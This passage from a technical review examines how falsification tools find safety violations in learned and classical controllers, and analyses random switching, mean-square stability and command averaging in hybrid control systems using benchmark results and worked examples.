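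The search may be especially likely to miss failures of learned controllers in this way. The benchmark's falsification page, *RQ2*, suggests that their trajectories give the search more local minima and more points where robustness changes abruptly. If so, some of the zeros in the table come from the test rather than from safe controllers. The benchmark can't distinguish the two cases because it includes no independent evidence of which controllers are safe.

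A later paper, *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025), tested three of the benchmark's plants using S-TaLiRo with simulated annealing, again with 30 trials of up to 300 simulations. Averaged over eight requirements, S-TaLiRo found violations in 26 of 30 trials for classical controllers and 18 of 30 for DDPG. These results point in the same general direction as the benchmark's, and the same two explanations remain possible.

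In the benchmark, no algorithm made the steam condenser's DDPG controller violate its requirement. In Yusuf and Gaaloul's later study, simulated annealing made a DDPG condenser controller violate its requirement in 26 of 30 trials. The benchmark allowed the pressure to deviate by 0.5 in either direction between seconds 30 and 35, while Yusuf and Gaaloul required it to stay between 87 and 87.5, a band half as wide. The tighter limit could easily explain the different results. If so, the benchmark controller stayed within its limit by an unknown and perhaps small margin. Reporting the lowest robustness value that a failed search reached, alongside the number of violations, would reveal such cases.

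The clearest example of missed failures comes from a yearly competition among falsification tools, whose results Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use for comparison. One of its plants is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. Random sampling found no violation in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each. The tool FReaK found a violation in each of its ten runs, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK first fits a simplified linear model to the plant's recorded behaviour, then computes which input would bring that model closest to a violation.

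Even if a hybrid controller never fails in testing, only a proof that covers all inputs could guarantee that it never will. Methods for proving this exist for systems with neural networks, but Song and colleagues note that they scale poorly and that researchers have mostly demonstrated them on simple examples.

### Searches designed for learned controllers

Several groups have tried to build searches that are less likely to fail on neural networks. One of these is FalsifAI, which *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes as the first of its kind for neural controllers. It keeps a queue of inputs and favours those that produce new patterns of neuron activity over time. A local search then starts from each queued input and tries to lower robustness. The idea is that unfamiliar activity may lead to unfamiliar behaviour. But Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues caution in *Assuring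 Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that coverage of a network's neurons is limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

In *Mosaic*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2023) instead build a coarse, abstract model of the plant and its controller from 20,000 recorded random runs. They compress the plant's state to three dimensions and cut each into ten intervals. Each cell of this grid becomes one state of the model. The transition probabilities are the frequencies in the recorded runs, so if 30 of 200 departures from a cell under a given command led to a certain neighbour, the probability is 0.15. A cell counts as dangerous if any recorded state in it had a robustness value below a threshold. If a cell mixes safe and unsafe states too much, a trained classifier divides it. The resulting labels matched the real ones 86 percent of the time for cruise control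 and more than 99.9 percent for the fuel system and the reactor.

For each candidate input, Mosaic uses the abstract model to estimate the plant's chance of entering a dangerous cell within ten steps. Candidates with a chance above 80 percent go into a queue, and an ordinary local search starts from each of them. Starting from many promising inputs addresses the problem of local minima.

Mosaic did best among four methods in 13 of 16 tests, each of which paired one controller with one requirement. For a DDPG cruise controller and a requirement on distance, Mosaic succeeded in 4 of 30 trials and Breach with CMA-ES in none. A version of Mosaic that fills its queue at random, without consulting the map, succeeded in 9 of 30 on the same controller. Across all five learned cruise controllers and the distance requirement, the successes out of 150 trials were 23 for random sampling, 31 for Breach,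 64 for Mosaic with a random queue and 75 for full Mosaic.

Most of the improvement over Breach therefore came from restarting the local search in many places, not from the map. The difference between 64 and 75 deserves little weight anyway, because three entries in the results table have the same times and simulation counts as entries for other controllers and requirements, which looks like a copying error.

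Simulation time limits all of these methods, and large networks are slow to run. In a self-driving example that Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) present in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, evaluating the network took 79 percent of the time for 50 trials, and simulating the car took only 14 percent. Their tool, Synthify, replaces the network during the search with a proxy program, a simple formula fitted to imitate it. For the self-driving car, the whole proxy is one line:

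steering = 0.207 · (heading angle) − 0.313 · (distance from centreline) − 0.272

When the search finds a violation with the proxy in control, Synthify repeats the run with the real network. If the network also violates the requirement, the tool reports the input. If not, the violation was spurious, and the tool uses that run to adjust the proxy's coefficients. An imprecise proxy can therefore slow the search or make it miss failures, but it cannot cause a false report.

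Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, a Python relative of S-TaLiRo, on eight simulated plants, with 50 trials per plant. Synthify found a violation in every trial, and PSY-TaLiRo in 54.5 percent of them on average. PSY-TaLiRo found none on three plants (a pendulum, a lane-keeping system and a line of eight cars). On the other five, Synthify took an average of 2.6 seconds per violation, compared with 33.2 for PSY-TaLiRo. When the team removed the proxy, Synthify's success rate fell to 51.7 percent, so the proxy does more than speed up the search. A linear formula may also give the search a smoother function to minimize, which would fit the explanation about local minima.

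These figures come from a set of plants that favoured Synthify. The eight plants were part of a collection of fifteen, and the team left out the other seven because their controllers had never violated a requirement in earlier experiments. The results show that Synthify finds failures where they exist, but not how far to trust it when it finds none in a controller with no known failures.

Synthify also addresses requirements with several parts. A search for a violation of "A and B" can stop at a violation of A every time and never test B. For the self-driving car, PSY-TaLiRo found violations of the limits on heading angle but none of the limits on distance from the centreline. Synthify works on one part at a time and sometimes picks a part at random, which raised the average share of parts for which it found violations from 46 to 84 percent. Engineers often build hybrids because no single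 controller meets all the requirements, so this approach should help in testing them.

The newest search method in this line, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' LLM-Falsifier, uses a language model to propose the inputs. The model receives the requirement, the signal names and the results of the last ten simulations, including the moment at which robustness was lowest. LLM-Falsifier did best, or tied for best, on 14 of 21 requirements from the competition. For six of them, it found a violation in the first simulation of every run, which a numerical method could do only by luck. Signal names such as "throttle" and "speed" can help the language model propose inputs that make a car go too fast.

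Its results on plants with neural controllers were mixed. It broke one requirement on the first attempt in all ten runs, although random sampling had never broken it. It broke another in only 1 of 10 runs, while random sampling did so in all 10. It never broke two others, which FReaK broke in every run. To save money, the team allowed only 100 simulations per run instead of the competition's 1,500, but FReaK needed only 31 and 45 on average for those two requirements, so the smaller budget does not fully explain the failures. As in the benchmark, it is sensible to run searches that work on different principles.

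### Testing the combination

Falsification treats the plant and its controller as a black box, so it applies to a hybrid unchanged. The constituents' own results do not carry over to the hybrid. Zheng and colleagues make the general point that strong results for one model do not establish that the system around it behaves correctly, and in the benchmark, one fuel-control hybrid failed in more trials than either of its constituents. Inputs that made a constituent fail are still worth running on the hybrid first, because a few simulations are enough to check whether the combination has fixed those failures.

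With random switching, the same input can lead to many different runs. If the controller is chosen by coin toss every second, a 50-second drive has 50 tosses and about 10^15 possible sequences of controllers. An input's robustness value is therefore random, but the benchmark's basic algorithm simulates each proposed input only once. If an input causes a violation in 10 percent of the sequences, a single simulation has a 90 percent chance of missing it. Ten simulations have a 65 percent chance of finding it, and 29 are needed to reach 95 percent. If the tester simulates every input 29 times, 300 simulations are enough for only ten inputs.

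Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes every run repeatable, so the search can compare inputs fairly. But the result holds for only one sequence of coin tosses, and the controller will use others on the road. A stricter alternative treats the sequence as part of the input, so the search looks for the worst combination of lead-car behaviour and coin tosses. Violations found this way could occur, although some may be extremely unlikely. A report on such a hybrid should state which of these procedures the tester used.

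Averaging involves no randomness or switching, so the same input always produces the same run. However, that run may pass through states that were not covered when the learned and classical controllers were tested separately.

A hybrid with a scenario-dependent rule is also repeatable, but it has a boundary at which control passes from one constituent to the other. If the rule switches when the error exceeds 0.5 and no test input produces such an error, only one of the two controllers has been tested. Even inputs that make the plant cross the boundary once may miss problems that arise when it crosses repeatedly or stays close to the boundary. Testers should record how long each constituent was in control, how many switches occurred in each direction and the plant's state at each switch.

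The boundary can also cause a search algorithm to get stuck if the algorithm relies on small changes in the input having small effects. Two almost identical inputs may fall on opposite sides of the boundary, activate different controllers and lead to very different robustness values.

Falsification offers a way to reach the boundary deliberately. The tester gives the search a requirement whose violation is harmless, namely that the hybrid never switches:

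□[0,50] (|e| ≤ 0.5)

Its robustness value is the distance between the largest error in the run and the switching threshold, so the search can favor inputs that bring the error closer to the threshold. Every "counterexample" is an input that makes the hybrid change controllers. A second search, for violations of hard safety requirements, can then start from these inputs.

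## Switching at random

Random switching is the simplest rule to build because the designer does not need to know which controller suits which situation. At the end of each hold time, the hybrid picks again at random and may keep the same controller. If both controllers are equally likely to be picked, each one stays in control for an average of two hold times before a switch, and sometimes for much longer.

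Each run of Song and colleagues' fuel system lasts 30 seconds, which allows 300 draws in the fast version (0.1-second holds) and 30 in the slow one (1-second holds). If the draws are fair, there is a 64 percent chance that a slow run includes at least four consecutive draws of the classical controller, leaving it in control of the engine for four seconds or more. In the fast version, that would take 40 such draws in a row, which practically never happens.

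### Results with short and long holds

The table shows how many of 120 falsification trials found a violation of hard safety, with the constituents' own totals for comparison.

| Plant | Constituents alone | Hold 0.1 s | Hold 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | MPC 21, DDPG 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Fuel control | PI and feedforward 20, DDPG 0 | 0 | 59 |
| Chemical reactor | MPC 118, TD3 0 | 0 | 90 |
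| Water tank | DDPG 0, TD3 0 | 0 | 0 |

In fuel control, the slow hybrid failed in 29 of 30 trials under Nelder–Mead and in all 30 under CMA-ES, even though these algorithms had never made either of its two controllers fail on its own. The fast hybrid, which combined the same two controllers, never failed.

S-TaLiRo's simulated annealing and SOAR searches found no violation by the slow fuel hybrid in 60 trials. The results split exactly by tool, as they did for two of the learned fuel controllers left out of the hybrid, so Breach and S-TaLiRo probably tried different kinds of input. Chance may also have helped Breach, whose searches needed 87 and 61 simulations on average to find a violation. If each simulation used fresh coin tosses and only 1 or 2 percent of runs violated the limit, an unguided search would need about as many. The 59 violations are good evidence that the slow hybrid can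 exceed its limit, but they don't show how often it would.

In the reactor, the slow hybrid did better than the classical controller but far worse than the learned one. The requirement covers seconds 25 to 30, when the slow hybrid draws a controller five times, so the classical controller runs for at least one of those seconds with probability 31/32. With 0.1-second holds, the classical controller also runs for about half of the window, but in stretches too short to cause a violation in any trial.

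The other two plants provide little evidence about hold time. The difference between two and five failures in 120 trials could easily be chance, and no search found a failure in any tank controller. On ordinary random inputs, random switching did worse than scenario-dependent switching in both plants.

Song and colleagues attribute the failures to an "inconsistent control logic" that comes with long holds. This explanation is incomplete, because the fast version changes controllers about ten times as often and is, if anything, less consistent. The difference has more to do with how far the plant can move during one hold. In the cruise-control model, the car's actual acceleration covers 18 percent of a commanded change in 0.1 seconds and 86 percent in a full second. A poor command that lasts a tenth of a second therefore has little effect on the car's acceleration before the next draw.

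### Hold time in a plant with one number

A plant whose whole state is a single error makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a good controller multiplies the error by 0.5 at every step and a bad one multiplies it by 1.3. A fair coin chooses between them. If the hybrid draws afresh at each step, the expected squared error changes by the factor

(0.5² + 1.3²) / 2 = 0.97

and so slowly shrinks. If each draw lasts for two steps, the factor per hold is

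(0.5⁴ + 1.3⁴) / 2 = 1.46

and the expected squared error grows. Both hybrids use the bad controller half of the time.

| Hold (steps) | Growth in one bad hold | Expected error, factor per hold | Expected squared error, factor per hold | Chance of ever reaching ten times the starting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.97 | 1.46 | about 5.5% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.16 | 2.42 | 17% |
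| 10 | 13.8 | 6.89 | 95 | 55% |

When each randomly chosen controller is held for ten steps, a single bad draw multiplies the error by 13.8, so at least half of all runs exceed ten times their starting error straight away.

The error in a typical run still shrinks in the long term, whatever the hold time. Over many draws each controller gets about half of the steps, and one good step and one bad step together multiply the error by 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65. After 20 steps, a run that has used both controllers equally often has 1.3 percent of its original error left. Yet with two-step holds, the expected squared error has by then grown 44-fold. Nearly all of this growth comes from rare runs. One run in 1,024 gets the bad controller in all ten holds. The error in such a run grows 190-fold, and these runs account for 80 percent of the expected squared error.

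Such runs matter even if the error would eventually shrink, because a real plant can reach its limits first. For example, a car may hit the car in front before better draws reduce the error.

With a factor of 0.97, the hybrid that draws at every step is stable but can still have large errors. If an independent random disturbance with variance σ² hits the plant at every step, the expected squared error settles at σ² / (1 − 0.97), or about 33σ², compared with 1.33σ² for the good controller alone. The hybrid's root-mean-square error is therefore five times as large, so an engineer who knows which controller is better has no reason to switch at random.

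### Mean-square stability

The number 0.97 comes from the simplest case of a general test. A randomly switched system is mean-square stable if its expected squared error goes to zero from every starting state. *Stability Checking of Markov Jump Linear Systems via Probabilistic Temporal Logic* (Becker and Hermanns, 2026) gives the standard test for linear plants with several state variables. Each controller, together with the plant, gives a matrix A that maps the current state to the next. The test combines these matrices with the switching probabilities into one larger matrix, and the system is mean-square stable exactly when all the larger matrix's eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value. For independent draws, the larger matrix can be the average over the controllers of A ⊗ A, which contains all products of two entries of A. With a single state variable, this is the average of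 the squared factors.

Longer holds can be handled by treating each hold as one big step, as in the worked example. Ogura and Martin (2014), in *Stability analysis of linear systems subject to regenerative switchings*, prove that stability can be judged over one whole cycle in this way for a broad class of random switching. Their example is an unstable plant whose controller breaks down at random, on average after one unit of time, and outputs nothing until the next maintenance visit. The plant is mean-square stable only if the planned interval between visits is shorter than 1.55 units. The broken controller corresponds to the bad constituent in the worked example, and maintenance limits how long it is in use.

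Whether a switched system counts as stable can depend on which power of the error is averaged. In the one-number plant with a draw at each step, the expected error is multiplied by 0.90 per step and the expected square by 0.97, so both shrink, but the expected cube is multiplied by 1.16 and grows. Higher powers give more weight to rare bad runs. *On the Mean Stability of a Class of Switched Linear Systems* (Ogura and Martin, 2014) describes how the stability test changes with the power. As the power approaches zero, the test requires only that typical runs converge. As it approaches infinity, the test requires, under certain conditions, stability under every possible order of switching. A hard safety requirement is closer to this second test, because a single bad run violates it. Mean-square stability is a compromise between the two, popular partly because it is easy to compute, while convergence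 of typical runs is generally hard to check.

Mean-square stability does give some protection against single bad runs. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, use it to bound the probability that a run ever leaves its permitted range. If the expected squared error falls by a factor ρ at each step and starts at 1, the probability of ever exceeding a limit L is at most

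1 / (L² · (1 − ρ))

For ρ = 0.97 and a limit of ten times the starting error, the bound is 33 percent. The true figure in the table is 0.5 percent, so the bound is valid but very loose. With two-step holds there is no such bound, because the expected squared error grows.

### When a short hold is the dangerous one

It would be convenient if shorter holds were always safer, but a plant with two state variables is enough to refute this. Suppose the errors are x and y, and the two controllers act on them through the matrices

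A1 = [[0, 3], [0, 0]]  and  A2 = [[0, 0], [3, 0]]

A1 replaces x with 3y and sets y to zero. A2 replaces y with 3x and sets x to zero. Either controller alone removes all error within two steps. For example, A2 turns the state (1, 0) into (0, 3) and then into (0, 0).

If A1 takes over after the first step, it turns (0, 3) into (9, 0). Alternating between the two at every step therefore multiplies the error by nine every two steps, without limit. If each controller instead runs for two steps at a time, the first one removes the error before the switch. Each controller needs two steps to remove the error, and its first step increases the error in preparation for the second. Switching between those steps leaves the plant with the larger error and skips the step that would have removed it.

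If the hybrid picks a controller by a fair coin flip at every step, the expected squared error grows by a factor of 4.5 per step. Nearly every run still ends at exactly zero error, because two identical draws in a row clear it. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 has any error left, but that error is 59,049 times the original. Because such runs are so rare, a tester who simulated a few dozen runs would probably conclude that the hybrid works very well.

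Learned controllers can interfere with each other in a similar way. In *SAC-MoE* (2025), one driving policy learned on a simulated vehicle with ordinary dynamics and another on a version with altered dynamics. A controller that switched between them did worse than the first policy alone, even with information from an oracle. It got stuck where the dynamics changed, oscillating between the policies' conflicting plans. These switches followed a rule, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about random switching, but a random draw depends even less on whether a manoeuvre is finished.

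### Very fast, very slow and in between

*Sensitivity to switching rates in stochastically switched ODEs* (Lawley, Mattingly and Reed, 2013) proves two results that help make sense of these examples. Both apply to linear systems in continuous time with random hold times. If the average of the controllers' matrices is stable, almost every run converges to zero when switching is fast enough. The same holds for slow enough switching if each controller is stable by itself.

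Fast switching works because the draws even out before the plant has moved far. In the earlier example of a braking lead car, one controller commanded −0.5 m/s² and the other −2.5 m/s². If both commands stay constant for a second and the lag is negligible, the car loses either 0.5 or 2.5 m/s with a one-second hold. With ten draws in that second, it loses 1.5 m/s on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 m/s. As the holds get shorter, this spread approaches zero and the car behaves as if it received the average command. *Numerical approximation for stochastic differential equations with state-dependent fast switching* (2026) uses this principle to simulate systems that switch so fast that the direct method diverges. It replaces the switching system with its averaged equation.

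The benchmark's fast hybrids fit this explanation. The hybrid that averages the two commands also never failed in fuel control, and it failed in only one of 120 reactor trials.

Fast switching can stabilise a plant that neither controller could stabilise alone. In an example by Lawley and colleagues, one controller lets the first error grow at rate 1 and shrinks the second at rate 2, and the other does the reverse. On average, both errors shrink at rate 0.5. Holding either controller for long would undo this, because each controller alone lets one error grow.

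Slow switching requires each controller to be good enough by itself. A stable controller may let the error rise before bringing it down, so it needs to run long enough to finish, and dwell-time theorems state how long is sufficient. An unstable controller does more damage the longer it runs. The same applies to a hard limit. The reactor's classical controller exceeds its limit on many inputs when it runs alone, so a hybrid that runs it for a second or more at a time will probably exceed the limit too.

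Neither theorem covers switching rates between the two limits. *On the stability of planar randomly switched systems* (2012) showed that two stable systems can converge or diverge depending on the switching rate, provided that some weighted average of them is unstable. Lawley and colleagues later found that this can happen without an unstable average. In their example, both errors decay at rate α under either controller, but each controller also feeds one error into the other with strength c. If c is ten times α, a controller can enlarge the total error by a factor of 3.7 before it decays. At certain intermediate switching rates, the next switch tends to come while the error is still enlarged, and the other controller then enlarges it again. If c is large enough relative to α, the error grows without limit in almost every run, although both controllers and their average are stable.

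With more state variables, the pattern can repeat. Lawley and colleagues construct systems that change from stable to unstable and back any number of times as the switching rate increases. Safe results at two hold times therefore do not guarantee safety at the hold times between them. In the water tank, searches found no failures of the hybrid at hold times of 0.1 or 1 second, but a designer who wanted to use 0.3 seconds would still have to test it.

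If each controller shrinks the total error without even a temporary rise, the error cannot grow at any switching rate, whatever the sequence of draws. This condition is demanding, and it is hard to check over all states for a neural network.

### What a random choice is good for

Random switching is a poor way to run a car or an engine, and its best use in a benchmark is as a baseline. Suppose a rule that switches according to the plant's state does no better than random switching that gives each controller the same average share of the time and holds it for similar periods. Then the rule has not identified when each controller is the better choice, and any improvement over either controller alone must come from the mixing itself.

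Randomness matters more in problems with a limit on an average. *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2020) notes that the best policy under such a limit can be random. Suppose an engine may emit at most 10 units per run on average. An economical controller emits 14 and a clean but expensive one emits 6. Used alone, the economical controller breaks the limit and the clean one stays further below it than necessary. Choosing each for half of the runs meets the limit exactly.

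The same idea can be used to meet a required probability of safety. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) look for the lowest-cost policy that stays within its limits for a whole run with a given probability. They show that a mixture of two deterministic policies is optimal. The controller picks one of the two at random before the run and uses it to the end. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) sets the probabilities so that the mixture meets the safety requirement exactly. If one policy is safe in 90 percent of runs at a cost of 10, and another in 99 percent at a cost of 20, choosing the safer one with probability 5/9 gives 95 percent safety at an average cost of about 15.6.

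In terms of the benchmark, such a mixture has a hold time as long as the run. This avoids all the problems of switching mid-run, but each policy must be acceptable for a whole run, which the bad controller in the one-number plant is not.

Schmid and colleagues warn that optimal policies of this kind can be "controversial". When every safe command has a high cost, the optimal policy may choose commands that are likely to violate the limit. The problem formulation also counts a run as unsafe from its first violation onward, so after that safe behaviour brings no further benefit and the policy only minimises cost. This may be reasonable for a limit on product quality, since the batch is already spoiled, but it is clearly wrong for a car that has come slightly too close to the one ahead.

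A limit on an average also allows single runs to exceed it. In the engine example, every run with the economical controller emits 4 units too many. *Markov Decision Processes with Long-Term Average Constraints* (2021) points out that chance can cause violations even when the optimal policy is known in advance. How much this matters depends on how violations are counted across runs. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) distinguishes a measure in which a good run can cancel a bad one from a stricter measure without such cancellation. To meet the stricter measure, its algorithm draws one of several policies at random for each run instead of using them in rotation. This keeps the expected violation of each run small, but the policy drawn may still break the limit.

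Similarly, a limit on the chance of a violation at each step can still allow a high chance of one over the whole run. If a car has a 0.1 percent chance of a violation at each control step, independently of the other steps, a 50-second drive with ten steps a second has a 39 percent chance of at least one. Cordiano and colleagues therefore impose their limit on the entire run. They also show that their algorithm converges to a deterministic policy, which depends on the plant's state and a few extra variables, one of which records whether a violation has already occurred.

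## Averaging and weighting the two commands

Song and colleagues also built an averaging hybrid for each of the same four plants, with the blending weight fixed at 1/2, and ran the same 120 falsification trials on each one.

| Plant | Constituents alone | Equal average |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | MPC 21, DDPG 2 | 6 |
| Fuel control | PI and feedforward 20, DDPG 0 | 0 |
| Chemical reactor | MPC 118, TD3 0 | 1 |
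| Water tank | DDPG 0, TD3 0 | 0 |

In the three plants where one of the two controllers was classical, averaging the commands failed much less often than using the classical controller alone. But averaging did not fail less often than the learned controller alone in any plant. The difference between six and two failures in cruise control could be chance.

The paper reports conflicting results for the reactor. The text says that no search found a violation with the averaged controller, but the results table records one, which SOAR found after 189 simulations. The table is probably right, since it gives a running time and a simulation count for that trial. SOAR needed only about 50 simulations to find a violation with the reactor's classical controller, so averaging made violations harder to find but did not eliminate them.

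In the reactor, averaging the two commands gave about the same peak error on random inputs as the learned controller. In cruise control, averaging did worse than the scenario-dependent hybrid. Song and colleagues recommend averaging when a plant is too complicated for a switching rule, or when the two controllers have distinct strengths. The second recommendation is doubtful, because an equal average gives each controller half of the command even where it is weak.

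### What averaging guarantees for one step

Suppose there is an ideal command u* at this moment. The learned controller misses it by a = u_learned − u*, and the classical one misses it by b = u_classical − u*. Since the weights sum to one, the blend misses it by w · a + (1 − w) · b, and

|w · a + (1 − w) · b| ≤ w · |a| + (1 − w) · |b| ≤ the larger of |a| and |b|

Whatever the weight, the blended command is therefore never further from the ideal than the worse of the two original commands. This also holds for plants with several actuators if the bars denote distance.

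Squaring the errors gives a more precise result:

(w · a + (1 − w) · b)² = w · a² + (1 − w) · b² − w · (1 − w) · (a − b)²

The first two terms on the right are the expected squared error of a hybrid that picks the learned controller with probability w. The last term is the amount by which averaging reduces that error. It depends only on how far apart the two commands are, so averaging helps most when they differ widely.

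In the earlier example of a braking lead car, the two commands were −0.5 and −2.5 m/s², which average −1.5. If the ideal command is −1.8, the controllers miss it by 1.3 and 0.7, and the average misses it by 0.3. If the ideal is −3, they miss it by 2.5 and 0.5, and the average misses it by 1.5, three times as much as the better controller. An equal average beats both controllers only if they err in opposite directions and the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

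The argument is limited in practice because it assumes that a command closer to u* is always better, and because it covers only one step, while a controller runs for thousands.

### Steering left, steering right and hitting the obstacle

Suppose an obstacle blocks the road ahead, and the car must pass at least 1 metre to the left or right of the obstacle's centre. One controller steers to pass 1.5 metres to the left and the other 1.5 metres to the right. Both commands are safe, but averaging them steers the car straight into the obstacle. Unequal weights prevent the collision only if one controller gets at least 5/6 of the weight, so 80 percent is not enough.

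The one-step argument does not apply here because bad commands lie between the two good ones, so the set of safe commands is not convex. Random switching with very short holds has the same problem, since the car then behaves as if it received the average.

Most of the research on this failure comes from shared control, in which a human operator replaces one of the controllers. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes a weighted average of the human's and the robot's commands as the de facto standard for shared control, used for wheelchairs among other things. Trautman shows that this average is the most likely joint choice under a probability model in which the human's input is a noisy measurement of the right path and the robot's preferences form a single bell curve around one best path. The wider the robot's curve, the more weight the human's command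 gets.

When there is an obstacle ahead, the robot's preferences should have two peaks, one on each side of it. The standard method keeps only one peak, which may not be on the side the human has chosen. Trautman proposes keeping all the peaks until the robot has taken the human's input into account, so that it can help on the side the human prefers.

The collisions also occur in experiments. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) used an automated search to find situations in which a robot arm and its operator perform poorly together. Blending caused collisions when the two inputs pointed to opposite sides of an obstacle, even with a nearly optimal simulated human. The team reproduced the scenarios on a real robot with a joystick. A method that used the human's input only to infer the goal, and left the motion to the robot's own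 policy, avoided the collisions.

*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when a blend will fail in this way. Linear blending is still one of the most widely used methods, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026). That paper enforces collision avoidance after the blend instead of relying on the two inputs being safe.

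None of the benchmark's four hybrids had to choose between two ways around an obstacle. In cruise control, if two accelerations are both low enough to keep the distance, any acceleration between them is too. The benchmark's good results for averaging are therefore weak evidence that it would work in tasks such as parking or overtaking, where that choice can arise.

### Two good controllers with an unstable average

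The matrices A1 and A2 from the discussion of random switching show what can go wrong over many steps. Suppose the plant has two actuators, and its next state (x, y) simply equals the command. The first controller commands (3y, 0) and the second (0, 3x), which gives exactly those two matrices. Either controller alone removes all error within two steps. Their average is

(A1 + A2) / 2 = [[0, 1.5], [1.5, 0]]

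and it makes the error grow by half at every step. From the state (1, 0), the plant goes to (0, 1.5), then to (2.25, 0), and after ten steps the error is 58 times the original.

The ideal command in this plant is always (0, 0), so the one-step guarantee is easy to check. In the state (1, 0), the first controller commands (0, 0) and the second commands (0, 3). Their average is (0, 1.5), which is half as far from the ideal as the second command. In the next state the controllers swap roles, and the average is again half as far from the ideal as the worse command. The guarantee holds at every step, but the error still grows without limit because half of the worse command is large enough to increase it.

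With unequal weights w and 1 − w, the growth factor per step is 3 · √(w · (1 − w)). It exceeds 1 for w between about 0.13 and 0.87, so the blend is stable only when it is close to one of the two controllers.

This plant has two actuators, but averaging can also destabilise a plant with only one. *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (2019) covers linear plants with a single actuator and controllers that multiply each state variable by a fixed gain. Any weighted average of two stabilising controllers is also stabilising when the plant has two state variables, but may not be when it has three or more.

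For example, suppose the command sets the rate of change of an object's acceleration, and the controller computes

u = −(k₁ · position error + k₂ · velocity + k₃ · acceleration)

This loop is stable exactly when all three gains are positive and k₂ · k₃ is greater than k₁. A gentle controller with gains 0.5, 1 and 1 is stable, since 1 is greater than 0.5, and so is an aggressive one with gains 70, 10 and 10, since 100 is greater than 70. Averaging them gives gains of 35.25, 5.5 and 5.5, which make the loop unstable because 5.5 · 5.5 is 30.25, less than 35.25. Oscillations shrink by half in four or five seconds under either controller alone, but double about every ten seconds under the average.

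A designer can look for this problem by measuring the long-run cost at many weights. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) notes that this cost rises to infinity for a linear controller at the boundary between stable and unstable controllers. A steep rise between two neighbouring weights can therefore be a sign that instability is near. A neural network has no fixed gains, but a smooth one behaves almost like a linear controller close to the target, so the test is useful there too.

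### A steering blend with a 92 percent learned share

Tatari (2026), in *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control*, tested the kind of blend this theory describes on a simulated car that travels at a constant 15 m/s and must return to the centre of its path. The car's state consists of its sideways distance from the path, heading error, sideways velocity and rate of turning. The controllers set the angle of the front wheels 20 times a second, up to 0.4 radians (23 degrees) either way.

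The classical controller is MPC with a horizon of 15 steps, or three quarters of a second. Tatari chose its weights by trying 243 combinations. The learned controller is a network trained with SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that rewards a policy for varied behaviour during training as well as for doing the task. Each training run lasted 150,000 steps, and each episode started with the car at a random offset of up to 0.4 metres from the path and a random heading error of up to 0.10 radians. Tatari repeated the training with five random seeds to see how much the results depended on chance.

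The hybrid uses the usual blending formula with

w = λ / (1 + λ)

and cuts the result off at ±0.4 radians. The parameter λ is the ratio of the learned share to the classical one, so λ = 1 gives equal shares and λ = 12 gives the learned controller about 92 percent.

Tatari chose λ by testing eight values on a single task, in which the car starts 0.2 metres off the path with a heading error of 0.05 radians. The score to minimise was the root-mean-square (RMS) sideways error plus half the peak error plus half the average steering angle. The table shows six of the eight values. The scores in the first and last rows come from applying the same formula to Tatari's results for the single controllers.

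| λ | Learned share w | RMS error (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC alone | 0 | 0.0283 | 0.1478 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0202 | 0.1401 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.0182 | 0.1383 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.0177 | 0.1378 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.0173 | 0.1375 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.0171 | 0.1373 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.0170 | 0.1372 |
| Learned alone | 1 | 0.0167 | 0.1370 |

The score keeps improving as weight shifts to the learned controller and is best when that controller acts alone, so on this task there was no reason to build a hybrid. Tatari chose λ = 12 over 15 because the scores were nearly identical and 12 left slightly more weight on MPC. An equal average already achieved 70 percent of the possible reduction in RMS error. Raising the learned controller's weight from 50 to 92 percent cut the error by another 3 millimetres but removed most of the classical controller's influence.

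Peak error should have favoured a cautious weighting, but it was 0.2375 metres at every weight. A car travelling at 15 m/s with a heading error of 0.05 radians drifts another 0.0375 metres in the first twentieth of a second, before steering can affect its position. MPC, the learned controller and the blend all peaked at this unavoidable value, and only a PID controller, which Tatari included for comparison, went higher. The score included half the peak error, which made up 86 percent of the winning score but did not help distinguish between weights.

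| Result | PID | MPC | Learned | Blend (λ = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS error (m) | 0.0319 | 0.0283 | 0.0167 | 0.0171 |
| Peak error (m) | 0.250 | 0.2375 | 0.2375 | 0.2375 |
| Average steering angle (rad) | 0.0028 | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0029 |
| Error after 20 seconds | almost zero | almost zero | about 4 mm | about 4 mm |
| Diverged, of 125 runs | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The blend behaved almost exactly like the learned controller and kept its small lasting offset, which MPC alone would have removed. The blend also stayed close to the learned controller when Tatari doubled the initial sideways error, doubled the heading error, added random disturbances or made the simulated tyres 20 percent less stiff than the controllers assumed. In all four cases the blend's RMS error was 2 to 3 percent higher than the learned controller's and well below MPC's.

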